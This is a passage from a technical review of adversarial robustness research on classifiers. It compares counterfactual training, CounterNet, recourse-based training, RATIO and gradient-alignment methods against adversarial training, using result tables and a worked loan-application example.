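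A gradient penalty favors shorter gradients, but CF-Reg favors a longer one when the gradient is shorter than √β and the score stays the same. The evidence for gradient penalties therefore doesn't apply directly to CF-Reg, even though both are meant to keep the prediction stable near the data.

DeepDefense, from Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018), is closer in design. It runs DeepFool on each training example and penalises a short distance to the boundary, relative to the size of the input. DeepFool takes several steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, so it can follow a curved boundary better than a single approximation can. The penalty grows exponentially as the distance shrinks, which gives priority to the examples that are easiest to attack. For misclassified examples, the penalty has the opposite sign, so training pulls the boundary towards them. DeepFool had to make larger changes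 to fool DeepDefense networks than ordinary networks, and the DeepDefense networks were also more accurate under FGSM. However, DeepFool was also used in training, and neither attack was as strong as PGD with random starts.

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, from Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), provides better evidence that enlarging margins can work. For each correctly classified example, it uses a PGD-based search to look for the shortest change that reaches the decision boundary. Ding and colleagues show that lowering the loss at that boundary point, computed with the original label, moves the boundary away from the example. Training stops enlarging an example's margin once it exceeds a set limit. Misclassified examples get only the ordinary loss, so training doesn't reward confident mistakes.

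Ding and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 47% for MMA training on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack lowered it to 41%, compared with 44% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. An undefended network scores close to zero under the same conditions, so most of the reported gain was real. But MMA training is a form of adversarial training, with a separate budget for each example. Its success supports the idea of enlarging margins, but does not show that CF-Reg could succeed without attacked examples.

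Including adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness either. Adversarial logit pairing (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) trains on PGD examples and penalises differences between the scores for an image and those for its attacked version. If the scores stay close, the prediction should stay the same. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy against targeted attacks with an L∞ budget of 16/255, far better than earlier defences.

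Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) then ran PGD for many more steps and reduced the accuracy to 0.6%. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, they plotted the loss around individual images and found that the method sometimes made it bumpier, so an attack with few steps could stop before reaching an adversarial example. With the penalty, the scores stayed stable under the original attack, but the nearby mistakes remained. A few steps of PGD would therefore be too weak a test for CF-Reg as well.

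Some regularisers produce robustness that survives stronger attacks, even without training on the loss of attacked examples. In *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalise the change in the loss gradient between an image and a point a short distance away, in the direction an FGSM attack would take. This discourages sharp curves like the one that hid the boundary in the example with a and b. Under AutoAttack, the resulting networks kept an accuracy of 38% to 39% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, only about five or six points below adversarial training. A margin term might therefore work better alongside a curvature penalty, which would bring the straight-line estimate of the distance to the boundary closer to the true distance.

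## The case from counterfactual training: one search, two uses

CF-Reg uses a single gradient to estimate where a counterfactual lies, and the 2025 preprint on it reports no attacks on the trained classifiers. Counterfactual training runs a full search, and Altmeyer and colleagues did attack the classifiers they trained with it. The early steps of each search change the input only slightly, so they supply adversarial examples "essentially for free", according to Altmeyer and colleagues, and the end point supplies a counterfactual.

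### What each search produces

In each round of training, the trainer picks a batch of training inputs, 1,000 for the simplest datasets and 5,000 for the others. For each input x, the trainer draws a random target class y⁺ that differs from the current prediction, and a real training example x⁺ of that class. Gradient descent then changes x to raise the probability of y⁺, while the classifier's weights stay fixed. It takes at most 30 steps by default.

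While the search runs, the trainer stores two points. The "nascent" counterfactual is the last point at which every input value has moved by less than ε. It keeps the label of x and serves as an adversarial example. The "mature" counterfactual is the point at which the probability of the target class reaches a threshold τ. In the main experiments, τ was 0.5 for seven of the nine datasets. With two classes, a probability of 0.5 marks the decision boundary, so the search stops soon after crossing it.

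A nascent counterfactual is a rather weak adversarial example. Plain gradient descent moves each input number in proportion to its gradient, so the number with the largest gradient reaches the limit ε first, while the rest are still well inside it. Suppose a digit image has 784 pixels, one with a gradient of 10 and the others with a gradient of 1. When the first pixel has moved by ε, the others have moved by only ε/10, and the score has changed by about 88ε. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε and changes the score by 793ε, about nine times as much.

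If the first step changes any number by more than ε, the only point left within the limit is the original input, and training on it is the same as ordinary training.

### The loss

The loss has four parts, here written for a single search:

$$L\big(M(x),y\big)+\lambda_{\mathrm{div}}\big[E(x^+,y^+)-E(x'_{\mathrm{CE}},y^+)\big]+\lambda_{\mathrm{adv}}\,L\big(M(x'_{\mathrm{AE}}),y\big)+\lambda_{\mathrm{reg}}\big[E(x^+,y^+)^2+E(x'_{\mathrm{CE}},y^+)^2\big]$$

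M gives the classifier's scores, x′_CE is the mature counterfactual and x′_AE the nascent one. L is the usual classification loss. It appears once for the original input and once, as the adversarial term, for the nascent counterfactual with its old label. E is the energy, which is simply the score with its sign reversed:

$$E(x,y)=-M(x)[y]$$

An input that scores 3 for "approve" has an energy of −3 for that class. The contrastive term (weighted by λ_div) therefore falls when the real approved form scores higher for "approve" or the counterfactual scores lower. Once the counterfactuals resemble real approved forms, these two effects roughly cancel and the term stops changing the classifier.

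The last part of the loss, a penalty on squared energies, prevents training from lowering the contrastive term indefinitely by making the scores more extreme. Altmeyer and colleagues set λ_div to 0.5 and, for most of the tabular datasets, λ_reg to 0.25. With these settings, the combined value of the contrastive term and the penalty is lowest when the real example scores 1 for the target class and the counterfactual scores −1. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they set λ_reg to 0.01, which moves those scores to 25 and −25. They found the results quite sensitive to λ_reg.

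The contrastive term comes from joint energy-based models (JEMs), which Grathwohl and colleagues introduced in 2020. A JEM is a classifier that also learns which inputs are likely. Its training objective splits into two parts:

$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)$$

The classification loss trains p(y | x). To learn p(x), the trainer generates inputs that have low energy under the current classifier, then raises their energy and lowers that of real data. Lower energy means higher probability, so the real data become more likely under the model and the generated inputs less likely. Grathwohl and colleagues generate the inputs by starting from random noise and following the gradient, adding a little noise at each step. Counterfactual training starts from a real input of another class and can stop as soon as the prediction changes, so its generated inputs should lie much closer to the data,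 near the parts of the decision boundary that an attacker would cross.

### Three ways to search

Altmeyer and colleagues tried three search methods. Generic is the method of Wachter and colleagues. REVISE searches the latent code of a variational autoencoder, so its results tend to look realistic. ECCCo searches the input space directly and adds an energy penalty, which leads it to inputs that the classifier itself scores highly for the target class.

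ECCCo gave the best results and REVISE generally the worst, even though REVISE is designed to produce plausible counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI* (Altmeyer, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, attributes this to REVISE's ability to return plausible counterfactuals even when the classifier has not learned what makes an example plausible. The plausibility comes from the autoencoder, which hides the classifier's faults. This is a reasonable way to give a loan applicant a plausible explanation, but it works poorly for training because the contrastive term can only correct faults that the counterfactuals expose.

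### Plausibility

The experiments covered nine datasets. Four were synthetic, with two input features and two classes. The others were MNIST and four tables about people or houses: Adult (income), California housing, credit card default, and Give Me Some Credit (GMSC). The classifiers were small networks, with one hidden layer of 32 units by default. The MNIST network trained on 11,000 images. For comparison, Altmeyer and colleagues also trained the same networks conventionally.

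They measured implausibility in two ways. One was the average L1 distance from a counterfactual to real examples of its new class. The other was the difference between the distribution of counterfactuals and that of the real examples, which is zero only if the two are the same. The table gives the percentage by which counterfactual training reduced each measure, with "n.s." where the change was not significant at the 1% level. It also gives the share of searches that changed the prediction within the step limit.

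| Data | Reduction in distance | Reduction in divergence | Searches that succeeded: conventional | Searches that succeeded: counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | 26% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Circles | 59% | 94% | 51% | 100% |
| Moons | 20% | 8% (n.s.) | 100% | 100% |
| Overlapping clusters | −2% (n.s.) | −28% (n.s.) | 98% | 86% |
| Adult | 0% (n.s.) | 34% | 99% | 68% |
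| California housing | 11% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 10% | 50% | 100% | 72% |
| GMSC | 11% | 25% | 100% | 94% |
| MNIST | 6% | −70% (n.s.) | 100% | 100% |

Counterfactuals usually became more plausible, but by less than the largest figures suggest. The 94% reduction for the circles was in a divergence that already rounded to zero under conventional training. On MNIST, the divergence result had a standard error of 218 percentage points, so it is uninformative. The distance measure is more stable, but it cannot fall by 100%, because even a real example lies some way from the other examples of its class.

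Altmeyer and colleagues attribute the weak result on Adult to its many categorical features, which they say let few counterfactual searches reach the threshold during training. This leaves the contrastive term with few counterfactuals to use. Altmeyer adds that people would ideally judge plausibility, but the experiments produced millions of counterfactuals, too many for people to judge.

With counterfactual training, the average change needed to reach a counterfactual rose by 41% on MNIST but fell by 27% for credit card default. Part of that fall may be because the average includes only successful searches. For credit card default, 28% of searches on the newly trained classifier failed, and these were probably the harder ones.

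### Resistance to attack

Altmeyer and colleagues measured robust accuracy by attacking the classifiers with FGSM and 40-step PGD, at L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.1. They plot the results as curves without giving the individual values. On the four synthetic datasets, the attacks had almost no effect on any classifier. On the other five, the conventionally trained networks lost accuracy quickly, in some cases falling to nearly zero, while the networks with counterfactual training lost much less under both attacks.

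Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same except on GMSC, where it dropped substantially. Altmeyer and colleagues note that the conventional network's accuracy on GMSC also fell especially fast under attack, and suggest that meaningless associations had inflated it. But they measured accuracy on test data that the network had not trained on, where memorised noise would not have helped, so the network must have relied on something that does predict the label in new cases. That something may still be a pattern that is easy to exploit, like the number of pets on a loan form, but giving it up lowers accuracy. The thesis concludes that the method delivers its benefits without reducing predictive performance, which is too generous given the drop on GMSC.

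PGD was a sensible choice of attack because forty steps of 0.01 can cover a distance of 0.4, enough to cross the whole perturbation budget and come back. But PGD, like FGSM, relies on gradients. Altmeyer and colleagues don't report results for AutoAttack, any gradient-free attack, or any attack designed for this defence, so gradient masking remains possible. The curves also end at a perturbation size of 0.1, too early to show whether accuracy eventually drops to zero.

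The budgets are small as well. The MNIST pixels in these experiments run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 0.1 is 5% of the range. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each MNIST pixel by up to 30% of the range.

With tabular data, it is less clear what an L∞ budget represents. An attacker who may shift every number by 0.1 can change marital status from 0 to 0.1, a value no website would accept. A dishonest applicant would more likely tell one large lie and leave most of the form unchanged, and the bank can learn little about that kind of attack from robust accuracy at 0.1.

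### Is it adversarial training under another name?

The adversarial term is a form of adversarial training, so the improvement over a conventional network is not, by itself, evidence that counterfactuals help. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore trained two more sets of networks, one without the contrastive term and one without the adversarial term.

Each term improved robustness on its own, but the full loss did so most consistently. In some cases, one of the partial versions began to lose accuracy at the larger budgets while the full version held steady. On GMSC and credit card default, the full loss gave the most robust networks even though its counterfactuals were no more plausible than those from the partial versions.

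Networks trained with the contrastive term alone were substantially more robust than conventional ones, even though they never trained on a slightly altered input with its old label. This result is important because it rules out the simplest sceptical explanation, that the adversarial term accounts for all of the gain.

The contrastive term partly does the same thing as adversarial training. In a two-class network, suppose a mature counterfactual lies exactly on the boundary, where each class has a probability of 0.5. If the trainer gave this point its old label and applied the usual classification loss, the gradient would push the target class's score down and the old class's score up, each with a strength of 0.5. The contrastive term, which has a weight of 0.5, also pushes the target class's score down with a strength of 0.5, so it does half of what adversarial training would do at that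 point. It also raises the target class's score at a real example. The penalty on squared energies adds a further push, which depends on the score.

Most mature counterfactuals are probably adversarial examples anyway, because the search stops near the decision boundary, and on a conventionally trained image classifier the nearest point across it rarely truly belongs to the new class. The contrastive term resembles MMA training, a kind of adversarial training, except that it drops the old label and adds a real example for comparison.

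Altmeyer and colleagues describe the version without the adversarial term as similar to a JEM, and note that earlier work had already found JEMs to be more robust than ordinary classifiers. The benefit may instead come from learning what real data look like, with counterfactuals serving only as a convenient source of bad examples. An experimenter could test this by replacing the mature counterfactuals with inputs generated from noise, as in an ordinary JEM, and attacking the networks again. Another test would be to compare robust accuracy across the three search methods, since REVISE should improve it least if the counterfactuals work by exposing the classifier's faults.

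The comparison with the adversarial term alone is also weak, because that term uses nascent counterfactuals. These are poor adversarial examples, so the term is easier to beat than adversarial training with PGD. The ablation shows that finished counterfactuals add something to a mild form of adversarial training, but these experiments don't test the more interesting question of whether they would add anything to training with PGD.

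### A by-product

Altmeyer and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They mainly aim to train classifiers whose counterfactual explanations are plausible and possible to act on, and they call the gain in robustness a "welcome byproduct". They say they neither try nor claim to match the best robust networks. They consider a conventionally trained network the right comparison because it isolates what their method adds.

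This is a fair reply where explanations are concerned. For robustness, the relevant comparison is with adversarial training, because a bank that already knows about that method wants to know whether to switch to counterfactual training. A comparison with an undefended network can't help the bank decide, since almost any defence improves on a network whose accuracy falls to zero under attack.

Altmeyer and colleagues also cite evidence of the reverse influence, that robustness improves counterfactuals. Augustin, Meinke and Hein found that counterfactual explanations are more meaningful when the classifier is robust, and Schut and colleagues found that plausible counterfactuals are easy to generate for groups of adversarially trained networks. In the ablation, the adversarial term alone often made counterfactuals more plausible, especially on the tabular data. Plausible counterfactuals and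 robustness may therefore occur together because adversarial training produces both.

Counterfactual training is reasonably fast on small networks. A convolutional network for MNIST took about 15 minutes to train conventionally and 30 to 45 minutes with counterfactual training, and applying the method only in the second half of training also worked. However, Altmeyer warns that the searches require more computation as the number of inputs grows, which could become prohibitive, and that results on small networks may not carry over to larger ones. Altmeyer calls the thesis's contributions "remedies, not a cure", since new attacks tend to follow every defence.

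Anyone who wants to run stronger attacks can use the public code. *Teaching Opaque Machine Learning Models Plausible and Actionable Explanations* (2026), the abstract of a JuliaCon talk given that August, describes the software as fully functional, with room for improvement in speed and documentation. It repeats the claim of improved robustness but gives no new results.

### Protecting a feature

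Counterfactual training can also treat some features differently from others, which matters for the applicant who invents pets. The bank can declare a feature immutable, so that the search may not change it. The trainer then sets that feature of the real example equal to its value in the counterfactual. Because the two examples no longer differ in that feature, the contrastive term does not change its weight in a linear classifier, while the weights on the other features continue to grow.

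Suppose salary and age each have a weight of 1, and an applicant of average age scores −1 because her salary is one unit below average. She can get the loan by lying about her age by just over one unit. If training raises the weight on salary to 2 but leaves age at 1, her score becomes −2 and the lie has to be twice as large. A real rise in salary of just over one unit is enough in both cases. In this example, protecting age makes the dishonest change harder but not the honest one, and a bank could protect the number of pets in the same way.

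Altmeyer and colleagues prove that protecting a feature lowers a linear classifier's sensitivity to it relative to the other features, if the features are independent within each class and follow normal distributions with the same spread in every class. Real data rarely meet these conditions. In their experiments, they protected age in the four tabular datasets and the top and bottom rows of pixels in MNIST. They measured sensitivity with integrated gradients, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Standardised sensitivity fell from 0.20 to zero for age in the credit card default data, and from 0.35 to 0.17 for the protected pixels in MNIST. But on GMSC, sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71.

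Protecting a feature also weakens the adversarial term. The search never changes that feature, so the nascent counterfactuals don't either, and the network is not trained directly against attacks on it. A bank that worries about false ages should let the adversarial examples change age even if the counterfactuals may not. The method as described uses one search for both, so this would require a second search. Even then, other features that vary with age could act as proxies for it, as Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge.

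### CounterNet

The contrastive term lowers the target class's score at a counterfactual. Two related methods raise it, which should have the opposite effect on robustness.

Guo, Nguyen and Yadav (2021), in *CounterNet*, train a classifier and a generator of counterfactuals as one network. An encoder compresses the input, a predictor turns the compressed version into a prediction, and a generator uses both to produce a counterfactual in a single pass. During training, the counterfactual goes back through the encoder and predictor to check that its prediction is the opposite of the original one. For two classes, with ŷ standing for the predicted probability of the favourable one, the three parts of the loss are the averages of

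$$(y-\hat y_x)^2,\qquad \big(\hat y_x-(1-\hat y_{x'})\big)^2,\qquad \|x-x'\|^2$$

The loss terms reward accuracy, a changed prediction and closeness. When x′ is very near x, accuracy and a changed prediction conflict. Suppose the true label is 1 and the network gives both inputs a probability of 0.9. The accuracy loss is only 0.01, but the loss for failing to change the prediction is (0.9 − 0.1)², or 0.64. If the two probabilities stay equal, the second loss reaches zero only when both are 0.5, so x would have to be on the decision boundary.

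Guo and colleagues proved that the two gradients point in conflicting directions in this situation, and found that training on the whole loss at once worked badly. They therefore update the network twice on each batch, first for accuracy and then for the counterfactuals. In their 2021 version, the second update can still change the encoder and the predictor, so it could move the boundary closer to the training data, which is the opposite of what CF-Reg is meant to do. Letting the second update change only the generator would prevent this.

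CounterNet worked well as a source of explanations. Its average accuracy across six datasets was within about half a percentage point of that of a network trained only to predict, and at least 98.7% of its counterfactuals changed the prediction. On the Adult dataset, it took 0.6 milliseconds per counterfactual, compared with 1.4 seconds for the method of Wachter and colleagues. On HELOC, a set of credit reports, its counterfactuals had an average L1 distance of 4.4 from the original inputs, versus 5.2 for the best of five earlier methods.

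Guo and colleagues take the shorter distance as a sign of better counterfactuals, and for an applicant, closer counterfactuals are better. However, the earlier methods explained a different network, trained only for accuracy. CounterNet's counterfactuals may be closer because its generator searches better or because its boundary has moved towards the data, which would make the network easier to attack. Running PGD on both networks would distinguish between these explanations.

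Guo and colleagues also describe CounterNet as more robust to small perturbations, but this robustness is different from resistance to attack. They undid the smallest changes in each counterfactual and checked whether the new prediction held. On a breast cancer dataset, it held for 94% of CounterNet's counterfactuals and at most 70% of those from other methods. This tests whether the advice still works when someone follows it only roughly. A network could pass the test and still change its prediction after a tiny, well-chosen change to the original input.

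### Training for recourse

Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, set out to guarantee that a person whom a classifier refuses has some realistic way to be accepted, which they call recourse. They adapt adversarial training to make such changes exist:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(g(x),y\big)+\lambda\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(g(x+\delta),1\big)\Big]$$

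Here g is the classifier's score, ℓ the loss, 1 the favourable label and Δ the set of changes a person could reasonably make. Adversarial training replaces the inner minimum with a maximum, and the label 1 with the original label y. Ross and colleagues instead find the most helpful permitted change and train the classifier to give the changed input the favourable label.

To find that change quickly, they replace the loss with a straight-line approximation, which turns the search into a linear program. If Δ allows each feature to move by up to a fixed amount, the solution moves every feature by the full amount in the helpful direction, exactly as a targeted FGSM attack would. Δ can also hold age fixed or prevent income from falling.

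Whether this creates adversarial examples depends on Δ. In the earlier loan data, people with above-average salaries repay, and the refused applicant's salary is one unit below average. If Δ lets her salary rise by 1.5, she can reach a form that belongs to someone who would repay, and the classifier is right to accept it. If Δ allows a rise of only 0.5, every form she can reach belongs to someone who would not repay. Training then rewards the classifier for wrongly accepting such a form, because the loss gives the changed form the favourable label whatever its true label is.

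After training, Ross and colleagues choose the acceptance threshold so that, with high confidence, at least a chosen share of people have recourse. A threshold of zero would guarantee everyone recourse by accepting everyone, so they look for the threshold that keeps performance as high as possible. They say that recourse improved without a noticeable loss of accuracy, but the F1 score, which balances missed positives against false ones, fell noticeably on Adult, from 0.70 to 0.64. It fell less on COMPAS, from 0.74 to 0.72, and on bail decisions, from 0.78 to 0.76.

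Ross and colleagues also report that the method does not make the classifier brittle. This is possible because the training mainly affects the changes in Δ, and only in the favourable direction. Turning an acceptance into a refusal may be no easier than before. But a dishonest applicant wants to turn a refusal into an acceptance, and can do so by falsely claiming any change in Δ. A bank should therefore measure wrongful acceptances separately, because an average over both directions could hide the increase.

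## Evidence from image classifiers, in both directions

Altmeyer and colleagues cite work on images for the claim that robust classifiers have better counterfactuals, and the evidence for it is good. There is less evidence that training for better counterfactuals makes an image classifier robust, partly because several of the relevant experiments did not measure resistance to attack.

The loan example suggests why robust training should help. The refused applicant is at (−1, −0.2, 0). With the original weights, (1, 6, 5), the nearest point on the boundary adds 0.04 to her salary, 0.21 to her pets and 0.18 to the unused field, which is useless as advice. L2 adversarial training turns the weights towards (1, 0.2, 0). With those weights, the same search adds 1 to her salary, 0.2 to her pets and nothing to the unused field, which is an explanation she could use.

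An ordinary image classifier responds to faint patterns that people don't notice, so a search for a change that makes it predict "cat" only needs to add those patterns. During adversarial training, the attacker can add or erase such patterns within the allowed size of change, so the network gains little by relying on them. It has to rely on features too large for the attacker to fake, such as ears or wheels, and a search has to alter those features to change the prediction.

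### Perceptually aligned gradients

A classifier has perceptually aligned gradients if changing an image along the classifier's gradient towards a class adds features that people associate with that class. Tsipras and colleagues found this property in adversarially trained networks but not in ordinary ones. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) also reports it under randomised smoothing, which trains a network on images with random noise and then combines its predictions for many noisy copies of each input. The property is therefore not just a side effect of training with PGD.

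Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain it by off-manifold robustness, or resistance to changes that move an image away from the region where real images lie. For example, a classifier that resists changes to the unused field on the loan form must have a small gradient in that field, so most of its gradient lies in directions in which real applicants differ.

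Those directions may still include features that don't affect the true label. When the two applicants' pets were 2 and −2, the largest-margin weights were (1, 2, 0), and the refused applicant's nearest boundary point adds 1 to her salary and 2 to her pets. Real applicants in the data differ in this way, but pets have no effect on repayment. A counterfactual for an image classifier could likewise add a recognisable feature that has nothing to do with the true label.

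*Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (Woods, Chen and Teuscher, 2019) used large attacks on robust networks to explain the networks' decisions. Pushing a photograph of a sandwich towards "donut" put a hole in the bun, and pushing it towards "horse" added legs. Woods and colleagues compared such images with heat maps, which mark the regions that matter most to a prediction. For one photograph of a cat, the heat maps for "cat" and "truck" were mostly the same, whereas the attacks made visibly different changes.

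### Robust training and counterfactuals on CIFAR-10

The most detailed test of this direction comes from Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*. They define a visual counterfactual for a target class t as

$$x^{(t)}=\underset{\|z-x\|_2\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\;\hat p_t(z)$$

where p̂ₜ(z) is the classifier's probability for class t. Unlike Wachter and colleagues, who minimise the change, Augustin and colleagues fix its maximum size and make the classifier as confident as possible within that limit. They deliberately left out a generative model because they wanted the classifier itself to learn which changes are meaningful.

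They also apply a true-label test like Freiesleben's. If a large change gives an image features of the target class, they no longer call the changed image adversarial, because its true class has changed or become ambiguous. The same attack can therefore produce adversarial examples on an ordinary network and label-changing counterfactuals on a robust one.

Their training method, RATIO, carries out adversarial training on two sets of images:

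$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{in}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\varepsilon_i}L\big(y,\hat p(z)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{out}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\varepsilon_o}L\big(u,\hat p(z)\big)\Big]$$

The first part is ordinary adversarial training on the labelled images. The second part uses images from outside the dataset, taken from a large collection of small pictures from the web. Its target, u, gives every class the same probability, and the attacker tries to make the classifier confident in some class. A related method, ACET, uses the second part but trains on the labelled images without attacking them.

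The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with AutoAttack as the attack. The ordinary adversarial training used an L2 budget of 0.5.

| Training | Unaltered images | L2 budget 0.5 | L∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| JEM | 92.8 | 40.5 | 7.2 |
| ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 | 12.7 |
| Adversarial training | 90.8 | 70.4 | 30.6 |
| RATIO, εᵢ = 0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 29.2 |
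| RATIO, εᵢ = 0.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 37.7 |

In 2020, 73.3% was a record for that L2 budget. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the outside images help by teaching the network to ignore misleading patterns and by giving it more images to train on. The gain was much smaller on photographs of house numbers, where robust accuracy rose from 68.1% to 68.4%. The researchers think the outside images look too different from house numbers to be useful there.

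The JEM result is relevant to counterfactual training because the contrastive term in counterfactual training comes from JEMs. The JEM had a little over half the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network at the L2 budget, and less than a quarter at the L∞ budget. Learning what real data look like therefore seems to give some protection, but much less than adversarial training.

Augustin and colleagues then generated counterfactuals for each network. With the ordinary network, the search quickly reached very high confidence by adding fine noise. With the adversarially trained and RATIO networks, which performed about equally well, cats gained pointed ears, cars gained wheels and deer gained antlers, often once the L2 change reached 1.0. The JEM and ACET networks, which were less robust, gave worse images, and the JEM's had many artefacts.

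The researchers judged this by eye and did not ask other people to rate the images. Their judgement is still fairly convincing, because the difference between noise and antlers is easy to see. On more varied photographs from ImageNet, the added features were recognisable but often misaligned, so the images looked synthetic.

RATIO's advantage is clearer in its confidence on images that belong to none of the ten classes. On these images, the adversarially trained network gave its top class an average probability of 56%, compared with 32% to 34% for RATIO. A counterfactual from the adversarially trained network can therefore have a high score before any feature of the target class appears, which could mislead someone who relies on the score.

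### Training the gradient directly

To test the reverse direction, an experimenter has to produce aligned gradients without adversarial training and then attack the classifier. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, did this by adding a term for every class t to the ordinary loss:

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{t}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\,g(x,t)\big)\Big]$$

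Here fₜ is the classifier's score for class t, and g(x, t) is the direction in which the image should change to look more like that class. The classifier never trains on a perturbed image. The loss depends only on the gradient's direction, unlike the penalties on gradient length that Ross and Doshi-Velez tested.

Ganz and colleagues tried four sources for g. Three subtract the original image from a representative of the target class t: an arbitrary training image from the class, the class average, or the nearest image in a limited set from the class. The fourth uses a diffusion model. Given a slightly noisy image, the model estimates one change that would make it a more likely picture of class t and another that would make it a more likely picture regardless of class. Subtracting the second change from the first gives the direction that makes the image more likely to belong to class t.

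On the loan data, the approved form minus the refused form is (2, 0.4, 0). The cosine between this difference and the original weights, (1, 6, 5), is only 0.27. It reaches 1 when the weights point along (1, 0.2, 0), which is also the direction that L2 adversarial training produces. Two real forms never differ in the unused field, so aligning the gradient with their difference removes the weight on that field, which augmentation left unchanged.

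Ganz and colleagues tested a similar case with points on a straight line in a plane. An ordinary network classified all the points correctly but put its decision boundary very close to the line, and a 10-step PGD attack reduced its accuracy to zero. A network trained with nearest-neighbour directions kept 75.5% accuracy under attack.

They then used AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 classifiers of two designs, ResNet-18 (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches). The table gives accuracy in per cent, with an L2 budget of 0.5 and an L∞ budget of 8/255.

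| Training | ResNet, unaltered | ResNet, L2 | ResNet, L∞ | Transformer, unaltered | Transformer, L2 | Transformer, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Towards one image | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 | 78.1 | 15.5 | 0.2 |
| Towards class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 0.2 |
| Towards nearest neighbour | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 | 79.0 | 13.9 | 0.2 |
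| Diffusion directions | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 | 85.8 | 61.0 | 22.1 |
| L2 adversarial training | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 | 72.8 | 43.0 | 8.1 |
| L∞ adversarial training | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 | 62.2 | 42.8 | 24.6 |

This is the best evidence that training for meaningful changes can make an image classifier harder to attack. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for gains this large. Raising λ also made the gradients look more meaningful and the network more robust.

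Ganz and colleagues call the diffusion version comparable to adversarial training, but their adversarially trained networks were fairly weak. At an L2 budget of 0.5, Augustin and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 70.4%, fifteen points more than the ResNet with diffusion directions. At a budget of 1.0, the diffusion version kept 30.4%, compared with 18.8% for Ganz and colleagues' own L2 adversarial training and 38.2% for Augustin and colleagues' network. Augustin and colleagues used a larger network, a ResNet-50, which may explain part of the difference.

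The method did better on datasets where adversarial training struggles. On STL, a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images, the diffusion version kept 66% accuracy under L2 attack, compared with 46% for adversarial training. It was also about 20 points more accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it did about as well as L2 adversarial training.

It is less clear that the gains come from anything specific to counterfactuals. Of the three simple directions, the one towards the nearest neighbour is most like a counterfactual, because it leads to a similar real image with another label. But on the ResNet it produced the least robust classifier, and pointing every gradient towards one arbitrary image of the class worked better. On the transformer, none of the three directions gave useful protection against L∞ attacks.

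The diffusion directions worked much better, but noise may explain part of their success. They describe how to change a noisy version of the image, so they reflect a region around the original image instead of a single point. Training on them could smooth the classifier, much as training on noisy images does in randomised smoothing.

Ganz and colleagues also added their loss to adversarial training, which is close to the comparison that the work on counterfactual training lacks. With L2 adversarial training, the added loss raised L2 robust accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7%. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training used here against L∞ attacks, it raised L∞ robust accuracy from 43.5% to 45.8%. The gains were larger against attacks in the norm each network wasn't trained on: 3.9 points for the L2 network and 5.3 for the TRADES network. Each comparison used only one network with the added loss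 and one without it, so the 0.9-point gain could be chance. The larger gains suggest that meaningful gradients can make adversarially trained networks more robust, but not that finished counterfactuals would.

### The same loss, measured differently

Ganz and colleagues' method uses the same cosine loss that Teney and colleagues used for gradient alignment two years earlier. Teney's group took g from counterfactual pairs. Here, each pair was a COCO photograph of an everyday scene and a version from which an image generator had erased one object. The classifier had to list the objects in each picture.

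The aim was to stop the classifier from inferring objects from others that often appear with them, such as a person from a surfboard. Adding edited images to the training data raised average precision on edited photographs from 58.1% to 64.0%, and gradient alignment raised it further to 65.2%. On photographs with combinations of objects absent from the training data, alignment raised average precision from 56.0% to 57.7%. The gains disappeared when random pairs replaced the real ones.

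These are gains on shifted data, meaning test data that differ systematically from the training data. Teney and colleagues contrast doing well on such data with resisting targeted attacks. Their method also aligns gradients with respect to extracted features rather than pixels. The classifier's input was a list of 2,048 features that another network had already extracted from each photograph, so the loss did not constrain how pixels affect those features. An attacker who changes pixels could still alter the features a great deal.

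Another difference is that Teney and colleagues needed real counterfactual pairs, while Ganz and colleagues got substantial robustness by training the classifier's gradients to point towards an arbitrary image of each class. The experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the results fit the loan example. To learn that pets are irrelevant, the classifier needs a pair of forms that differ only in salary, but it can learn that the unused field never varies from any two real forms.

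### Generated counterfactuals under attack

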